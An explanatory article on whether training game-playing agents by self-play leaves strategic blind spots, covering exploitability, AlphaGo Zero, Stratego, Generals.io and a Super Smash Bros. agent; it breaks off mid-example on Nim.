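# Self-play versus human data in training game-playing agents: does training only against oneself leave strategic blind spots?

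## How game agents are trained, and what a blind spot is

Self-play trains a game-playing program against copies of itself. Arthur Samuel used a version of it for checkers in the 1950s, and it has since been used to train programs that beat the strongest human players at Go and the team video game Dota 2. The main alternative is to train on records of human matches, and many systems combine the two. Self-play needs no human teacher and can generate as many games as the computers can run. But a program that has only played itself may be strong against itself and weak against anyone who plays differently. Some researchers think enough self-play removes this problem, some want opponents built to find the program's weaknesses, and some think training has to include people.

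### Policies, rewards and the self-play loop

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, here a game. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. In current systems that function is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Because the output is a set of probabilities, the agent can choose different actions in the same situation, and a small change in the weights makes an action slightly more or less frequent.

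Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and the only feedback is a number called the reward. In Go, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the game ends. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) write this total as $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$ in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

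In self-play the loop runs as follows:

1. Start with a network whose weights are random, and put a copy of it in the opponent's seat.
2. Play a batch of games. Record every situation, the action taken in it and the final result.
3. Change the weights so that actions from won games become likelier in similar situations, and actions from lost games less likely.
4. Replace the opponent with a copy of the updated network and go back to step 2.

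The simplest rule for step 3 is $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The gradient is the direction to move the weights $\theta$ to make action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. The result $R$ sets the sign of the step, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The rule is crude because it credits every move in a won game, including the bad ones, and only averaging over many games separates good moves from bad. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, notes that the signal gets less reliable the more steps lie between an action and its reward. A common fix is to train a second output to predict the result from each situation, and to credit an action only when the result is better than predicted. Board-game programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, also search ahead before each move, so the network trains on better moves than it would have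 picked without searching.

In self-play, the agent generates its own training data. If it stops trying some kind of move, that move disappears from the games and the network learns nothing more about it. Designers add randomness so that the agent still tries moves it would rarely choose, but exploring always trades off against playing well. Plaat uses "tunnel vision" to describe what can happen when an algorithm samples only from the policy it is improving.

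### Learning from human matches

Imitation learning starts from records of people playing, split into pairs of a situation and the action the player took in it. Training treats that action as the right answer and raises its probability, typically by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ averaged over all the pairs. It uses no reward and no opponent. The method, also known as behavioural cloning, is the same supervised learning used to train image classifiers. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally. Human players don't, so the network learns their bad habits along with their good ones.

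Gerald Tesauro trained Neurogammon, a 1990 backgammon program, on 400 games he had played himself. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from 160,000 games by strong players, or 28 million positions, according to Plaat. Self-play then refined the resulting network. Datasets have since grown much larger. *Cortex* (2026), which describes an agent that imitates human play in the shooter Quake, cites a policy called NitroGen that learned from 40,000 hours of play across more than 1,000 games.

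The best-known flaw of training only on expert games is compounding error. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a policy trained this way has no experience of the states its own errors lead to. One slightly wrong step takes the agent somewhere the expert never went, its next move is worse, and the errors accumulate. More expert games do not fix this. One remedy is to let the agent play and ask the expert what to do in the positions it reaches. Self-play has roughly the opposite gap, because the agent sees plenty of its own errors but few of the situations that only a different kind of player would create.

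### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum, and so is a match between two teams if each team counts as one player. Two-sided zero-sum games have an exact measure of how badly a policy can do.

Write $u(\pi, \sigma)$ for the average result of policy $\pi$ against an opponent's policy $\sigma$. The best response to $\pi$ is the policy that does best against it, which in a zero-sum game means the one that holds $\pi$'s result lowest: $b(\pi) = \arg\min_\sigma u(\pi, \sigma)$. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium yields the same average result, the value of the game $v^*$, and an equilibrium policy secures at least $v^*$ against any opponent whatever. Exploitability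 is how far a policy falls short of that guarantee:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - u(\pi, b(\pi))$$

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) use this formula for a single player and then average over both seats. Anyone comparing published figures therefore has to check which version each paper reports.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who always plays paper, rock loses, paper ties and scissors wins, so the player's average score is $0.5(-1) + 0.3(0) + 0.2(+1) = -0.3$.

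| Opponent always plays | Average result of the 50/30/20 mix | Average result of the uniform mix |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | +0.1 | 0 |
| Paper | −0.3 | 0 |
| Scissors | +0.2 | 0 |

An opponent who mixes the three moves gets a weighted average of these rows, so the best response to the 50/30/20 mix is to always play paper, and the mix has an exploitability of 0.3. The uniform mix, which plays each move a third of the time, breaks even on average against any opponent and is the game's only equilibrium.

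If the 50/30/20 player plays against a copy of itself, both average zero. The same is true of every policy in a symmetric zero-sum game, however poor, so an agent's score against its current copy doesn't show how exploitable it is. Training still responds to the player's preference for rock. Paper wins more often against such a copy, so the player becomes more likely to choose it. Scissors then starts to win more often, and after that rock does again. Zhang and colleagues note that training against only the latest copy can cycle like this, which is one reason to draw opponents from a pool of older copies as well.

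Exact exploitability is impractical to compute in most games people care about, because finding a best response means searching the whole tree of possible play. Timbers and colleagues call the calculation barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and Go has around $10^{170}$. Researchers instead freeze the policy and train an exploiter, an agent whose only task is to beat it. Because the policy no longer changes, this is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The amount the exploiter wins is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, and an exploiter that finds no weakness may have trained too little. Timbers and colleagues tested neural-network exploiters in two games small enough to check, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, and the exploiters recovered between 86% and 97% of the exact figure.

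The same experiments show how much a head-to-head score can understate an agent's weakness. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium agent beat an agent trained by a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm by 0.72 a game. A best response would have taken about 2.4 a game from the losing agent, slightly more than from a player who acts at random. Exploitability is also a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that in chess, a strong program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how hard the exploit is to learn.

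### Four failures that go by one name

"Blind spot" can mean any of four things, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

An *exploitable weakness* is a flaw that a determined opponent can bring about and punish, and exploitability measures this kind of failure. In 2022 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a Go program that is stronger than AlphaGo but misjudges large groups of stones connected in a ring, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*.

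*Bad play in positions never met in training* can occur without a hostile opponent. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a Go problem from a Japanese collection of 1713 whose shapes are so unusual that the strong programs of 2019 missed many of its key moves. An opponent may have no way to force such a position in a real game, and the gap makes the agent exploitable only when one can. For example, OpenAI's 2017 agent for one-against-one Dota 2 lost a game to the professional Pajkatt, who bought an item called a magic wand unusually early. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains that the agent had never played anyone who did so. The developers then added the purchase to the training games.

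*Failure to profit from mistakes* means not exploiting errors that people make but copies of the agent do not. For example, the uniform player in rock-paper-scissors averages zero against someone who always plays rock, although paper would win every game. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) measured this failure in Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck. Against deliberately flawed opponents, an agent trained by self-play against its best past versions won about 0.03 big blinds (the standard betting unit) a hand. An agent that had also trained against such opponents, and could look back at earlier hands, won about 0.38. In the larger Leduc poker the figures were roughly 0.5 and 1.0, and the second agent also won more against flawed opponents that neither agent had faced before. Because the opponents were scripts, the experiment measures the gain from predictable errors but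 does not show how much an agent would gain from people's errors.

Go and chess programs show a version of the same failure. Jane Street observes that programs trained in the style of AlphaZero, a self-play system for Go, chess and shogi, start to play extremely badly once they are well behind, because every move looks almost certain to lose. The choice of move still matters against human opponents, who, unlike a perfect player, find some winning positions much harder to win than others. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, addressed this problem by tuning a network on games in which it started a knight down against an engine that emulates strong human play. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that the program, starting a rook down, won 18 games, drew 8 and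 lost 5 against strong club players and masters. The developers had also improved the program's search, so the result is not due to the training opponent alone.

*Failure to cooperate with unfamiliar partners* arises when success depends on a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if everyone uses it. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own, two copies of an agent might settle on a colour hint as the signal to play a card. A newcomer who reads the hint as a warning will hold the card back. Both partners may be skilled, and no opponent is exploiting a weakness. Driving agents trained by self-play show a similar problem outside games. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes agents that thread aggressively through narrow gaps, and finds that 30 minutes of human driving data markedly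 improves their coordination with computer stand-ins for people.

### Why team games are harder

Go has two players who both see the whole board, and a game lasts about 150 moves. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings. To play well, an agent has to infer what the other team is doing from what it saw earlier. OpenAI Five, the system that Berner and colleagues built, makes about 20,000 decisions in a match and chooses among thousands of possible actions each time. With so many decisions, the final result is very weak evidence about whether any one of them was good, and self-play can cover only a small fraction of the situations that might come up.

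The third difficulty is teamwork. Five players share one result, so a good action can go unrewarded because a teammate blundered elsewhere. In pure self-play, copies of the agent play as its four teammates as well as its five opponents, and the team can become strong by relying on habits that no outsider shares. Even if a team has zero exploitability, that holds only for the five policies that trained together, and the team may become exploitable if a stranger replaces one of them.

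## The case for training by self-play alone

In a two-player zero-sum game, some policies are safe against every opponent, including unfamiliar ones. If self-play can find such a policy, the agent does not need to train on human games. This argument applies to Go, chess, two-player poker and the board wargame Stratego, but not to games with several independent players or games in which the agent has human teammates.

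### The minimax argument

A developer who wants an agent that beats people could simply maximise its average result against people. But Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that this requires a known opponent or a known mix of opponents, which may be too expensive to identify and may not even exist. People also change how they play once they have studied an agent. The usual alternative is the minimax approach, which looks for the policy with the best worst case. The argument for self-play then goes:

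1. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value $v^*$, as John von Neumann proved in 1928.
2. An equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ secures at least that value against any opponent, so $u(\pi^*, \sigma) \ge v^*$ for every $\sigma$.
3. A best-responding opponent holds $\pi^*$ to exactly $v^*$, and an opponent's mistakes can only raise the agent's result.
4. Self-play reaches an equilibrium policy, or comes close to one.
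5. So an agent that has trained long enough by self-play will not lose on average to anyone, and its developers need to know nothing about how people play.

The first three steps are mathematics, and they tolerate some error, because a policy with exploitability $\varepsilon$ still gets at least $v^* - \varepsilon$ against every opponent. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games a low exploitability is usually enough to win reliably in practice. The guarantee "will not lose on average" assumes that the players swap seats, since one seat may be better than the other. In an extreme case, a small version of the board game Hex with hidden moves, the first player can always win, so a perfect player in the second seat loses every game against a perfect opponent.

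Step 3 is a weaker result than it may seem, because an equilibrium policy doesn't gain from many of its opponent's mistakes. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, forfeit, that loses to the other three. The equilibrium policy still mixes rock, paper and scissors equally and never forfeits. Against someone who plays rock 90% of the time and forfeits the other 10%, it averages +0.1, all of it from the forfeits. Always playing paper would average +1. An equilibrium policy gains only when the opponent makes a move that does badly against the equilibrium itself. People make many such moves in a long game, so near-equilibrium play can still beat them by a wide margin.

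Step 4 is the weak premise, because training can cycle without settling. It can also seem to settle when the agent has stopped trying the winning reply. Timbers and colleagues, for example, trained an exploiter that beat an AlphaZero-style Go agent by exploiting how it handled scoring at the end of the game. Step 4 is still plausible, because in a symmetric zero-sum game a policy that no opponent can beat on average is an equilibrium, so self-play has solved the game if there is truly no way left to beat the current copy. Whether step 4 holds well enough in practice is an empirical question, and the first famous evidence came from Go.

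### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, which started from human games, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and the rules of the game.

AlphaGo Zero's network produces two outputs for each position: a probability $p(a)$ for every move $a$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Before choosing a move, the program searches ahead. It follows the lines that the network rates as promising, evaluates the positions they lead to, and spends more of its search on the moves that turn out well. The share of the search that each move received, $q(a)$, becomes the target for the network. If $z$ is the result of the finished game, training reduces

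$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a q(a)\,\log p(a),$$

apart from a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the prediction of who will win. The second has the same form as the loss in imitation learning, except that the moves to imitate come from the search and not from a human expert. A human record has a fixed standard of play, whereas the search improves whenever the network that guides it improves.

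After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The designers had also changed the network and the search, so this score does not isolate the effect of training without human data. Silver and colleagues made a better comparison by training a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. This network was stronger at first and predicted professional moves better, but the self-play network overtook it in playing strength within the first day. Some of the moves on which the self-play network differed from professionals were therefore presumably better than theirs.

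The comparison shows that self-play can beat imitation, but few people would propose imitation alone. AlphaGo Master, a later version of AlphaGo, is a closer comparison because it used much the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero started without them, yet it reached Master's level in 21 days and had surpassed every earlier version after 40. Master also kept some handwritten inputs, so the human games were not the only difference between the two.

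AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it went from random play to a superhuman level in each game within 24 hours and beat a world-champion program in each. Plaat notes that all earlier strong chess and shogi programs relied on a different kind of search and on game-specific rules of thumb. In chess and shogi, AlphaZero therefore used neither human games nor human judgement written into the code. The learning method was general, but each game needed its own network, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

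These are all match results, and a program can have a strong match record and still have an undiscovered weakness, as later attacks on Go programs showed. Go, chess and shogi also suit self-play because both players can see the whole position. Neither player has to be unpredictable, and a program can search forward from the actual position.

### Self-play when information is hidden

Hidden information makes step 4 harder to defend. In poker or Stratego, a player has to bluff, but not too often. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, explains that the more a player bluffs, the more the opponent expects it, and the less each bluff is worth. Self-play can therefore swing between bluffing and calling, as it does between moves in rock-paper-scissors. The update rule in the previous section is a policy-gradient method, and *NashDreamer* (2026) cites proofs that a closely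 related rule cycles like this and never reaches equilibrium, both in one-move games and in longer ones with hidden information.

For about a decade, many researchers took this to mean that plain self-play was the wrong method, and they built more elaborate ones. Fictitious play trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones, and the double-oracle method trains it against an equilibrium mixture of them. Counterfactual regret minimisation tracks how much better each alternative would have done at every decision in the game, and shifts towards those that would have done best. In their exact forms all three converge to equilibrium, but they are hard to combine with neural networks. Fictitious play and double oracle, for example, have to solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem at every iteration.

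Rudolph and colleagues suspected that policy-gradient self-play had never had a fair trial. Their starting point was magnetic mirror descent, a simple method that had done surprisingly well. At each step it chooses the new policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,[q(A)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(A)$ is the average result of action $A$, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term favours actions that win. The second penalises distance from a fixed reference policy $\rho$, often uniformly random, and the third penalises distance from the current policy so that no single step is too large.

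Rock-paper-scissors shows why the second term helps. Against the 50/30/20 mix from the previous section, rock averages −0.1, paper +0.3 and scissors −0.2. An agent that only maximises its result switches to playing paper every time, which is as exploitable as the game allows. With a uniform reference and $\alpha = 1$, and ignoring the third term, the best choice is about 29% rock, 44% paper and 27% scissors, and the swings in the agent's strategy shrink over many rounds. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the best choice is 98% paper. In most games, though, the equilibrium is not uniformly random, so a large $\alpha$ keeps the agent away from it. A common solution is to start with a large $\alpha$ and reduce it during training.

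PPO, the policy-gradient method that trained OpenAI Five for Dota 2, has rough equivalents of all three terms. Rudolph and colleagues therefore predicted that PPO and similar methods, properly tuned, would match or beat the more elaborate algorithms. Testing this required games large enough to be interesting and small enough to allow exact measurement. They chose five:

| Game | Information states | First player's average result at equilibrium |
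|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-faced dice each | 15.7 million | +0.02 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | +0.67 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt rules | 23.3 million | +0.55 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 6.1 million | +1.00 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 board, abrupt rules | 27.3 million | +0.38 |

An information state is everything a player has seen and done up to some point in the game. In the phantom and dark games, neither player sees the other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose another or, under the abrupt rules, loses the turn.

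A direct calculation of the best response in Dark Hex would have to handle about 19 billion game states. Rudolph and colleagues instead stored each player's policy as a list of that player's own possible sequences of observations and actions, which is far more compact. They generated payoffs as needed instead of keeping them in memory. For the board games, they also divided the work among processors by the 81 possible two-move openings. One evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. The published figures are averages over both seats.

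The experiment compared three policy-gradient methods with four alternatives: one based on fictitious play, one on double oracle, one on regret minimisation, and R-NaD, a regularised method that DeepMind had used for Stratego. It tested each algorithm with 50 settings per game, running each setting three times. Each algorithm's best five settings then got ten fresh runs, so that a lucky run during tuning could not decide the outcome. The 7,000 runs, of 10 million steps each, took more than 345,000 processor hours in total.

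None of the four alternatives outperformed the policy-gradient methods, which performed about equally well. The regret-minimisation algorithm was uncompetitive in every game. The double-oracle algorithm did poorly in most, although it sometimes found an exact equilibrium in Dark Hex. Fictitious play and R-NaD matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse. Direct matches between the trained agents produced a similar ranking.

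This suggests that much of plain self-play's bad reputation came from poor tuning. It does not overturn the proofs about cycling, since the winning methods all had randomness built into their objective and limits on the size of each step. Rudolph and colleagues offer some reasons why earlier researchers might have missed the right settings. Those researchers expected policy gradients to fail, and they often judged agents by direct matches, in which A can beat B and B beat C while C beats A. The settings that work also use a stronger push towards randomness than is normal in single-player problems.

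Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence and explicitly decline to call their hypothesis established. Four of the five games are much alike, dozens of variants of the losing algorithms went untested, and in preliminary runs every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps. The ranking is also relative, so even the least exploitable algorithms may still be exploitable. Even so, people who argue that self-play needs a pool of specially built opponents can no longer cite the failure of plain self-play as settled fact.

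### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego is a much larger test of the same idea. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag, identifying enemy pieces mainly by fighting them. DeepMind (2022) reported that its self-play agent DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. DeepNash used R-NaD, which also penalises distance from a reference policy but periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. *NashDreamer* notes that this procedure provably converges to an equilibrium, but the proof assumes exact updates and so does not apply to a neural network that learns from samples.

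Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, present Ataraxos, an agent much stronger than DeepNash. It learned from self-play with a method they call dynamic damping, which starts with a strong push towards randomness and large learning steps, then shrinks both according to a fixed formula. Reducing the push towards randomness too quickly often produced an agent that was easy to exploit. Ataraxos also searches ahead from its current situation during a match, so its strength does not come from the trained policy alone.

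Training took about 160 million games and cost less than $8,000, using 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a week and four for another four days. DeepNash needed about 5.5 billion games, at an estimated cost of $3 million to $4.5 million. Minimax arguments often hold only "given enough training", and a cost as low as $8,000 makes that condition easier to meet.

Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom many regard as the best Stratego player ever. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the games, describes the margin as unprecedented at the top level, where the risks players must take normally keep results close. At a demonstration during the 2025 world championship, the agent won 38 games and lost 2.

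The match with Niemeijer is better evidence than most exhibition games because Ataraxos played a fixed strategy and Niemeijer knew it. He could look for a weakness in one game and return to it in the next. Vincent de Boer, another former world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer, one of the best human players, looked for weaknesses but did not find one he could exploit reliably. However, he had only twenty games to search, while an artificial exploiter can play millions.

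Sokota and colleagues also report state-of-the-art results in Hanabi and in dou dizhu, a card game in which two players team up against a third. These results support the training method but not the minimax argument, which gives no guarantee in Hanabi because all the players share one score.

Ataraxos does not show how many of its techniques a self-play agent needs. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use as few as possible in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. Their agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against a current copy of itself, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Over two months on the public ladder, it finished first in all ten weekly standings and beat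 the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

Straka and colleagues also modified plain self-play in two ways. A random policy almost never finds a distant enemy base by chance, so they started training with the bases a few steps apart and gradually moved them to normal distances. The network they entered on the ladder was a running average of the weights from roughly the last thousand updates. They suggest that averaging preserves replies to opponents that the current copy no longer meets, which is one purpose of an opponent pool. The averaged network was stronger than the latest one throughout most of training.

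An earlier Generals.io agent by Straka and Schmid first learned to imitate expert games, then trained with extra rewards against a small population of opponents. They found that without the extra rewards, self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The new agent trained without such rewards and beat the old one 22–1, and its one loss was due to a dropped connection. More training may have fixed the aggression, but the network and simulator had also changed, so the match can't show whether the human games helped or hurt.

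### Does human data hold an agent back?

Some supporters of self-play argue that human games are harmful as well as unnecessary. DeepMind (2017) made a milder point when it introduced AlphaGo Zero, saying that for some problems human knowledge is "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable". Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, went further and credited the program's power to its no longer being constrained by the limits of human knowledge. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh as saying that systems based on reinforcement learning can far outperform those that depend on human expertise. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*, an account of the Generals.io project, links the idea to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to overtake systems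 built on hand-coded human knowledge.

Training only to imitate humans limits how well a network can play, because the loss is lowest when the network plays each move exactly as often as the humans did, mistakes included. Always picking the most popular move filters out some individual blunders, but not the errors that most experts share.

The harder case is an agent that imitates people first and then improves by self-play. It can in principle leave human habits behind, but the habits affect what it tries. Under the basic policy-gradient rule, the average push on a move's score in the network is

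$$\pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[q(a) - v(s)\bigr],$$

where $q(a)$ is the average result after move $a$ and $v(s)$ is the average result from the position $s$. If people almost never play a certain move and the imitating network gives it a probability of 0.01%, the push is a thousand times weaker than for an equally good move with a probability of 10%. The agent might take a very long time to discover that the experts were wrong. A search guided by the same probabilities has a similar bias, because it spends little effort on moves that the network considers unlikely.

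The reply is that starting from human games need not limit how strong an agent becomes. AlphaGo started that way and went on to beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master, which did too, reached a level that took AlphaGo Zero three weeks to match. A random start doesn't free an agent from bias either, because early accidents decide which moves a self-play agent keeps trying. The formula above applies both to the moves it drops and to those that people neglect. In Generals.io, a random start was so unhelpful that the designers had to rearrange the map. Designers can counter either kind of bias by making the agent explore more.

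The claim that human data does harm is also in tension with the minimax argument. If self-play reliably reaches equilibrium, it should do so from a human starting point too, and human games would at worst waste some time. But if a human starting point can trap an agent permanently, then self-play does not reliably reach equilibrium, and an agent that starts from random play might get trapped somewhere else.

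## The case that self-play hides an agent's own weaknesses

The minimax argument works only if self-play reaches an equilibrium or comes close to one. Critics of pure self-play doubt that it does, because the agent gets all its feedback from games against copies of itself, and it can do well in those games while remaining weak. Training may cycle through the same strategies, never reach the positions that a different opponent would create, or leave both copies making the same mistake.

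### Cycling and forgetting

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains against only its latest copy can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock in three updates. If each update is a full best response, every new version beats the one before it in every game, so a chart of those results would show perfect progress even though the agent's exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible.

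The agent also forgets how to beat strategies it no longer faces. When it moved from paper to scissors, it gave up its winning reply to rock, and training did not penalise this because no copy was playing rock any more. Neural networks forget similarly, because the updates that improve play against the current copy also change the weights that produced the older replies.

The average of the versions is much better than any one of them, because over a full cycle the agent plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium mix. To use this average, the agent keeps its old versions and picks one at random before each game, so an opponent cannot know which one is coming. But averaging isn't always enough. If a win with rock counted double, the agent would go through the same cycle and still play each move a third of the time, and an opponent could beat that mix by always playing rock.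 To make the average reliable in general, the designer has to change the opponent that each new version trains against, as fictitious play does.

### Missing coverage

An agent learns only from positions that occur in its games. The previous section gave the average push that the basic policy-gradient rule applies to a move in a given position. Over a whole training run, that push also depends on how often the position comes up:

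$$d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[q(a) - v(s)\bigr],$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of games that reach position $s$. If getting there takes three choices that the copies each make 1% of the time, $d(s)$ is one in a million. The network may still play sensibly in such a position because it resembles more familiar ones, but training hardly ever checks.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, give a small example of how gaps in the data mislead a learner. They add a move called Rock2 to rock-paper-scissors, with the same results as rock, and train on a fixed set of recorded games in which Rock2 only meets scissors. Rock2 wins all of these games, so training teaches the learner to always play it, although paper would beat it every time. A self-play agent would soon correct this mistake, because it would play Rock2 constantly and its copy would learn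 to answer with paper. Wrongly rejecting a good move is a more persistent mistake, because the agent then stops playing that move.

### Shared error

Self-play can also fail in common positions. If both copies of a Go program treat a weak group of stones as safe, the defender doesn't protect the group and the attacker leaves it alone, so it survives. The program then learns to predict that such groups survive, which is true in its own games but false against anyone who attacks them.

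*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) points out that if both players start with the same strategy and update it by the same rule, their strategies stay identical at every step, so in this simplest form of self-play neither can get ahead of the other. Real systems add randomness, so the attacking copy will sometimes make the right first move by accident. But punishing a mistake often takes a sequence of accurate moves. If the attacker needs five moves and plays each one 2% of the time, it will complete the sequence about three times in a billion attempts. Searching ahead improves these odds, but the network that misjudges the position also guides the search.

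### An agent tuned to its own faults

In a hypothetical strategy game, an agent can rush, attacking early with a small force, or expand, building up its economy before attacking. Unlike human players, the current copy of itself that it trains against neglects defence.

| Agent's plan | Wins against the copy | Wins against people |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 80% | 40% |
| Expand | 55% | 70% |

Self-play uses only the column for the copy, so the agent picks the rush. Its training results look excellent, but it wins 40% of its games against people when it could have won 70%.

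Self-play corrects this fault. The copy loses four games in five, so training rewards it for defending. Suppose it tries to defend in a share $d$ of games and, when it tries, defends as well as people do. The rush then wins $80 - 40d$ per cent of the time and expanding wins $55 + 15d$ per cent. The two are equal at $d = 25/55$, or about 45 per cent. Once the copy defends more often than that, the agent does better by expanding, and it learns this without seeing any human games.

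However, the copy loses more often to an expanding opponent when it has spent resources on defence, so it gains from defending only if the agent rushes in more than about 27% of games. At equilibrium the agent rushes 27% of the time, the copy defends 45% of the time, and the agent wins about 62% of games. Simple self-play may circle around this point without settling. If it does settle, the agent no longer has an exploitable weakness in this part of the game, but it wins only about 62% of games against people who always defend, 8 percentage points less than if it always expanded.

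Now suppose people know another tactic, building a hidden base near the agent's own, that beats the agent 90% of the time when played well. The copy tries it by chance in one of every 100,000 games, and plays it so badly that it wins only 20% of those games. Because the tactic usually loses, training makes it even rarer. The agent never has to learn a defence, and its win rate in training doesn't reveal the problem.

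The two weaknesses differ in how soon an agent benefits from learning to punish them. Even a weak defence helps against a rush, so small updates can build on it. The hidden base needs a dozen steps to work together, and most partial versions lose. Enough exploration would eventually find any tactic the agent has some chance of playing, as supporters of self-play can point out, but that may take far more training than is realistic.

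### The Smash Bros. agent

In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) described a fault of this kind in real agents. They trained networks to play a 2001 Nintendo fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. The reward was +1 for a knockout and −1 for being knocked out, plus a small amount for damage. Their first networks trained against the game's built-in computer player and learned to beat it, sometimes by tricking it into killing itself. Even weak competitive players would have had little trouble with these networks, because the built-in opponent played nothing like an experienced person.

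Firoiu and colleagues trained a network against old versions of itself for two weeks and took it to two major tournaments. They list its results against ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. The network scored more knockouts than each of them, 65 to 36 in total. One was S2J, whom some consider the world's best player of Captain Falcon, the character used in the matches. The network beat S2J by four knockouts to two.

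Then one player tried crouching at the edge of the platform. The network stopped attacking and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suggest that training lacked diversity, since the network had trained only against old copies of itself, none of which had played this way. Random exploration was also unlikely to produce the tactic. The agent acted 30 times a second, so occasional random actions would hardly ever add up to several seconds of crouching.

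The agent had already trained against old versions of itself, and it still had the blind spot. Old versions protect against forgetting, but they don't expose the agent to anything it has never done. Firoiu and colleagues next trained separate networks for six characters by having them play one another for several days. These networks did not show the same strange behavior, and later networks trained against them found no crude trick that beat them. The researchers tentatively declared the weakness resolved. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the characters and the length of training had also changed. The later networks might also have missed an exploit that would be obvious to a person.

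The tournament results are also weaker evidence of strategic skill than they might seem, because an agent can win many exchanges on speed and still understand poorly what its opponent is doing. The agent reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with more than 200 for a human, and it had trained to play only one character on one stage. Captain Falcon's slow attacks reduce the benefit of fast reactions but don't remove it.

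### Nim, where every mistake is visible

In Nim, unlike most games, researchers know the right move in every position, so they can count an agent's blind spots. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The winning method dates from 1901. Write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move is losing; otherwise that player can win by making every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the first player wins by taking the whole heap of 9:

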